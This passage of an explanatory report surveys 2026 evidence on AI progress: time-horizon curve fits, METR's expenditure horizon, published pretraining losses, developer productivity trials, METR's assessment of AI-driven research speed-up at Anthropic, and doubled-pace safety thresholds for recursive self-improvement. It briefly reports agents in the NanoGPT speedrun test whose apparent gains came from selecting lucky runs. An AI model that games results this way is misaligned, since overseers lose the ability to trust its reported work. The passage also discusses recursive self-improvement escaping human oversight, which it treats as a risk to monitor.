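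The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty varies with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

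The leading models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of their rapid growth in task length in those years took relatively little improvement. But growth didn't slow afterwards. Each doubling took just under four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and this whole range lies above the easy stretch. Easy doublings therefore can't fully explain the faster pace since 2023.

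### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) saw signs of a slowdown in the same measurements. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve reached its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, on 6 June 2025. If that was right, the exponential period had ended months before they published the paper in February 2026.

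Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR measured them on a logarithmic scale. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10-minute miss counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes in the original estimates, as for GPT-5, whose horizon was more than two hours. The few newest models therefore dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they judged the curves only on the data used to fit them.

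They also offered an explanation for a slowdown. In their second model, a system's ability is the product of its base model and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, can look exponential until the final one levels off. On this view, reasoning training kept up the growth just as improvements to base models were running out, and only another breakthrough could sustain it further. Kurzweil makes a similar argument about technology in general, but he expects the next breakthrough to come in time to keep growth going.

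Later models allow a test of the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after June 2025, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above that ceiling. The newer set of tasks tends to give recent models longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55%, the increase for GPT-5, would bring it to only about 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours.

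The two-part model has also done badly, though it has been tested for less time. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast fell below METR's exponential after about 3 July. Even that exponential was too low. According to Cotra, the long-run trend implied a horizon of less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but the best models reached about 40 hours in November.

METR had warned against this kind of forecast because early data give little indication of where the ceiling is, which is also why Modis's population curve was so uncertain. For the same reason, the failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out a later levelling-off. Ge and colleagues presented their S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they were right that a good exponential fit can't guarantee continued growth. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was a better test because it measured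 how well each one predicted the performance of later models.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon for problems where the aim is to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human does better on larger ones.

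Such a point exists because today's agents make quick gains and then stall, while people start more slowly but can keep going. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who soon pick all the apples within reach. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, and paying for a second run of the same agent adds little.

This measure avoids two weaknesses of the time horizon. The time horizon scores each task as pass or fail, so an agent that just misses the pass mark gets the same result as one that achieves nothing. It also doesn't specify how much an agent may spend on computing power, which can matter a great deal in AI research, where experiments are often a large part of the cost.

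METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two of the most active contestants told METR, in effect, that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then had six agents try to beat a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.

The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the contest maintainer's standards for merging.

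METR concluded that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect on this problem. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments, which the agents probably ran inefficiently. METR thinks cheaper experiments would barely change the result, because the agents would run out of ideas at about the same point. The estimate of human costs is rough, and the method leaves out people who work with agents. The agents' developers may also have trained them on this very contest, which would make them look better than they are on new problems.

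The results show improvement from one generation of models to the next but can't provide a growth rate, because a horizon that starts at zero has no doubling time. The measure would also stop working if agents became good enough to beat people at every budget, because the two curves would never cross. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

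## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. Benchmarks and time horizons can measure progress only while the best models still fail some of the tasks, but pretraining loss doesn't require tasks.

AI companies have used pretraining loss in their own research for years but have rarely published it. OpenAI released its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before, a larger acceleration than any benchmark index or time horizon has shown. But it hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, when models were improving quickly by other measures.

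### Calculating loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all the tokens:

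loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 25%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is 1.46. A better model that gives "chocolate" 50% has a loss of 1.23.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.46 corresponds to a perplexity of 4.3, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 4.3 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

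Loss can keep improving after a benchmark has saturated, because a model that raises the probability of the correct token from 90% to 95% gets a lower loss even though its best guess stays the same. OpenAI could therefore score every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 on the same text.

Loss has a floor, which is the E in the scaling law that Ho and colleagues used, because some of what people write is unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. As loss approaches the floor, it must fall more slowly, even if models are still becoming more useful.

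Loss falls predictably with scale when it is well above its floor, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measured them on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because models are less likely to have seen copies of it on the web.

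The losses in the table come from two news summaries of his post, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from the formula, and the last is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
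|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. METR has since put the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

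At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. It's much harder to say what a model with that loss could do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

If computing power grows steadily, scaling laws predict that loss will fall by a smaller amount each year, because each year removes the same percentage of the reducible loss that remains. For the fall to accelerate, something else must have changed at OpenAI or in the way it measured its models.

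### A slow baseline

The sevenfold speed-up is partly due to how the loss fell in the period before it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 in a year or less. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. So most of the decline that METR's first line spreads over 2022 to 2025 happened near the beginning of that period.

Progress then nearly stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The pace of 2026 looks extraordinary compared with that period, but it is at most about twice as fast as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

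GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026. OpenAI first reached that level at a higher cost, then went back to base models with a higher loss. A trend based only on record losses would therefore bend less sharply than one that includes every model.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the time of the bend in METR's graph.

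On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for these runs, especially if some overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it.

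A rough calculation supports gw. If OpenAI's training runs stayed the same size for two years while the largest runs elsewhere grew fivefold a year, OpenAI needed a 25-fold increase to catch up. Two years of threefold annual efficiency gains would multiply that by 9, for a total of 225. Under the rule that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, an increase of that size would eliminate about 40% of the removable loss. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.15 since GPT-4, so catching up on scale and efficiency could explain the whole fall if at least 0.38 of GPT-4's 0.91 was removable. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

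A backlog can only be cleared once. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly.

Faster research would be a more lasting cause, particularly if AI were doing some of it. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent burst of results in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His forecast is about the future, so it is little evidence that AI-driven research caused the bend in February 2026, though AI may already have helped with parts of the work.

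OpenAI may also have simply used more computing power. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If the points then fell on a single smooth curve, larger runs would explain the acceleration. If the newer models were well below the curve of the older ones, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data.

A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at history. If OpenAI added a lot of code to its training data in 2026, its graph would exaggerate the general improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained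 on different data. They found better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better designs 3.7 times, although they think data might matter less for larger models.

### Tokenizers and a small test set

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and changing it changes the loss. *Don't Worry About the Vase* raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to about 200,000. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* lists this dependence on vocabulary as a weakness of the measure.

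Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a line of code into 25 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.9 on each, for a total of 22.5. If the new tokenizer cuts the same line into 20 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.125, even though the model predicts the line just as well. A larger vocabulary therefore tends to make newer models look worse, so an uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. That change can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

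The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard set would raise all the losses but wouldn't bend the trend by itself. A bias towards particular kinds of code would be more serious. If the test set and OpenAI's newer training data both contained a lot of one programming language, the loss would fall faster than on a broader sample. OpenAI could easily check this by repeating the measurement on several larger sets.

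### Anthropic's curve

A second company's figures help distinguish between these explanations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not the loss values.

Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this difference if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up after those years. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain the apparent acceleration at Anthropic, so a smaller acceleration across the industry remains possible.

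Progress on capability indices also sped up at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist split the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was a later use of the same kind of reinforcement learning. Although both companies' rates doubled, the industry as a whole sped up by a factor of about 2, not 4. Similarly, a sevenfold change in one company's loss is weak evidence of the pace of the whole field.

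### Falling loss and rising capability

Progress on OpenAI's pretraining loss and progress on its capability scores sped up roughly a year and a half apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025. Over the same period, the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed.

Researchers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the capability gains from that later stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. (Epoch AI's own table gives o3 a score of 147.) At the early-2020s pace of 8.3 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

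The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss fell steeply but record ECI scores kept rising at about 15 points a year. METR's own capability index, the MCI, showed no break in trend at that time either.

METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Similarly, a person can get more sums right by learning to use scratch paper, without getting better at mental arithmetic. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so improving either skill raises their scores, whereas loss reflects only next-token prediction. METR suggests that the balance between the two skills has shifted from one OpenAI model to another.

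This explanation fits the period up to GPT-5.2 well, since reinforcement learning taught models to reason in writing while their base models stayed much the same. It explains 2026 only if gains from long reasoning slowed just as pretraining sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, even though reasoning models arrived in that period. Since the measure didn't capture that advance, it can't show that AI progress as a whole became seven times faster in 2026. The data also begin with GPT-3.5 in 2022, so they can't test the claim of a compressed century for the first five years after the transformer.

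### Loss as a shared yardstick

Pachocki published the figures mainly to propose a way of controlling the pace of AI. Under his plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledges that publishing the losses helps OpenAI's competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

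Pachocki argues that intelligence comes from training a better compressor, and that other techniques mostly harness it. A good predictor of text can also compress it, because the compressed file has to store only the information the predictor couldn't supply. At GPT-3.5's loss, OpenAI's code would take up about 1.4 bits per token, and at a loss of 0.76, it would take up 1.1. If Pachocki is right, loss directly measures the main source of progress.

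Kaplan wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but names three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, as o3 demonstrates. It is also easy to game, since a company could keep its loss above the limit by leaving text resembling the test set out of its training data. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the waiting time developing better training methods to use once the limit moved.

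The first drawback is the strongest, because OpenAI's own figures support it. Pachocki could reply that reasoning training needs a good base model, and Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for the later gains. But scores rose for three years while losses barely changed, so a limit on loss would have missed a lot of progress. If companies agreed to such a limit, they would also have a reason to keep their losses just above it, and the loss curve would then reflect the agreement as well as the pace of research.

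## Evidence from inside laboratories on whether AI speeds up AI research

Benchmarks, time horizons and loss curves measure how capable AI models have become, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on how much those models help people make further advances. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own research and publish only part of it, so outside researchers began by timing ordinary programmers.

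### Controlled trials of programmers

Much of AI research is programming, and trials that randomly allow or forbid AI can show whether it saves programmers time. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of this kind, which tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Programmers had to build a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. This task favours AI because there is no existing code to understand and there are many similar programs to imitate.

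Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a more realistic trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

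The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their code unusually well. The gap between the measured times and the developers' impressions matters beyond this study, because many later figures on AI's usefulness come from asking employees.

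METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) published these results in February and called them unreliable evidence of how much AI was helping programmers.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most,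 so METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most worked 25% faster. Self-reported gains are far larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

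### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have free access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

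In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026 it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. METR's estimates from the AECI depend a good deal on how METR analysed the scores.

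| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 also plausible) |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR gives two possible explanations for why the factor falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the rivals' scores are inflated and 1.9 is closer to the truth.

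METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the factor of 1.9, that would make AI's speed-up about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Both the 1.9 and METR's high figure of 3 are far below 10. METR is confident, according to Lorica, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

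Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose where its conclusions relied on missing material. Cotra reports that the redactions include the reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

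METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes, and this counts somewhat in its favour. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family larger than its Opus models. A bigger model can raise the top score once without making research faster. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models could show a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the usual pace before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. With those models included, the estimated factor is 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

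dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, redrew METR's graph in several ways and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If that is the right description, Anthropic's lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central figure.

nostalgebraist's explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year later than OpenAI, is harder to dismiss. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody gave coding agents the credit for OpenAI's similar change of pace in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet, so it isn't obvious why the same pattern should need a new cause the second time.

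METR concedes that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Its finding on training compute also counts against the idea that Anthropic simply spent more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic could still have gotten better at reinforcement learning, and the evidence that might rule this out is redacted.

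Later scores may help decide between the two explanations. If reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present rate, whereas a feedback loop could make them rise faster. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that an internal Anthropic model had reached 186.3 on the AECI by early December, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that gap is about three months of progress. A commenter in the thread considers the new score in line with the recent trend. That would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, but it wouldn't refute METR's, because AI may have to help more and more just to keep the pace steady.

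### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, argues that AI must more than double what researchers get done to double the pace of progress, because capability grows through both training compute and better methods. If each normally provides half the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Given the uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

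Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold to double or triple that rate. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing no faster than before. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster research, AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

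She compares the uplift to working in a bubble where a researcher experiences ten days of thinking, reading and typing for each day outside, not to gaining a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the uplift at about 12 times, which she finds a surprisingly good match.

The match is weak support, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Squaring also magnifies any error in the earlier steps. If the true speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic would require methods to improve only 1.6 times as fast and labour to rise only about 2.6-fold, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

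Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

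Davidson is unsure whether computing power for experiments will limit the speed-up. A twofold speed-up from extra labour shows that experiments were not yet a hard limit, but they could become one later. MacAskill and Moorhouse had the same uncertainty about laboratory science.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, tried to work out what this means for research. Kwa (2026) began with a standard economic formula:

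researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI. If M is 8 and β is a half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

It also assumes that code can partly make up for other kinds of work. Kwa checked this by assuming that code is a weaker substitute for other work. In the extreme case, where extra code is useless without more of the other work, total code could at most double, so an eightfold rise rules that case out. Under milder assumptions the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9, because the different ways of getting eight times the code nearly cancel out. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

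In these figures, a line of AI-written code counts the same as an earlier line. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to roughly 2. Researchers also ask agents for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Some researchers may produce more code because it has become fun.

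Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He doubts that wordier AI code explains most of the increase in code per person, because it rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

Faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rough formula, in which the overall speed-up equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 in labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. Eight times the code could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its progress. The company said then that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement.

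Anthropic's employees gave higher figures in a March survey, with a median of four times their former output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken at face value, this would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Its author thinks this is very unlikely.

Human working time is a better unit than lines of code, if someone can estimate it. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing fraction of the days they contributed, people produced work that would have taken more than an estimated 24 hours without AI. This method corrects for padded code, but it still counts features nobody needed.

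### Code and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's records show a similar gap between writing code and doing research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, tracks its researchers' use of agents, their code and their experiments. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observes that code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that this should lower confidence in METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should have sped up OpenAI's research about as much.

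A count of experiments can't establish whether AI speeds up research. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a wasted one. OpenAI had warned in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, but it believed that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. By its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged the results.

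The agents' reliability varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running finished models).

Anthropic and OpenAI both say AI does more to carry out research than to direct it. This can speed up a company considerably, because its researchers can test more of their own ideas, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade would need AI that can replace the researchers.

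### A doubled pace as a safety threshold

Kaplan argues that, while alignment remains uncertain, AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which then does the same) without human oversight. Anthropic's threshold of twice the pre-AI pace of progress is meant to give warning before that happens. To apply it, the company has to know its pace before AI, its current pace and how much of the difference AI caused.

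In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

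METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report, from February, for relying on a small staff survey. METR (2026) also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate that research. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses the second objection, but it requires a baseline.

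METR's baseline ends in October 2025, eight months after Anthropic released Claude Code, so AI may already have been speeding up research during that period. If so, the baseline is too fast and the true factor is higher than 1.9. An earlier baseline would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on which months the company chose. On the public ECI, the pace before reasoning models was anywhere from 6 to 13 points a year, depending on the starting date. The result also depends on the measure, and OpenAI's pretraining loss would give a factor of about seven. The interval on the AECI is 1.5 to 2.8, so careful analysts could disagree about whether the same scores show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

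Kwa worries that the threshold could trigger too late, because it counts only acceleration from AI. Computing power is roughly tripling every year. If it grew eightfold in two years while researchers' uplift reached 3.5, AI research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a factor of two.

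## Records of scientific and mathematical discoveries

Faster AI research would compress a century of technological change into a decade only if it led to discoveries in other fields. Counting discoveries tests for this compression more directly than AI benchmark scores do, because most benchmark questions have known answers, while a new proof, drug or algorithm adds to human knowledge. A count also covers the whole field, including work that people do without AI.

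To count discoveries, researchers choose a list of open problems, or a record that people keep trying to beat. They date each solution or new record and compare the rate before and after some point. The list should predate the period they study, because otherwise its compiler may include problems just because AI has solved them.

Simple counts also give a trivial result the same weight as a great one, and publication timing can distort them. *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once on 26 October 2026. A graph of results per day would show a large spike on that date, mostly because of when the company chose to publish.

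### METR's 22 public series

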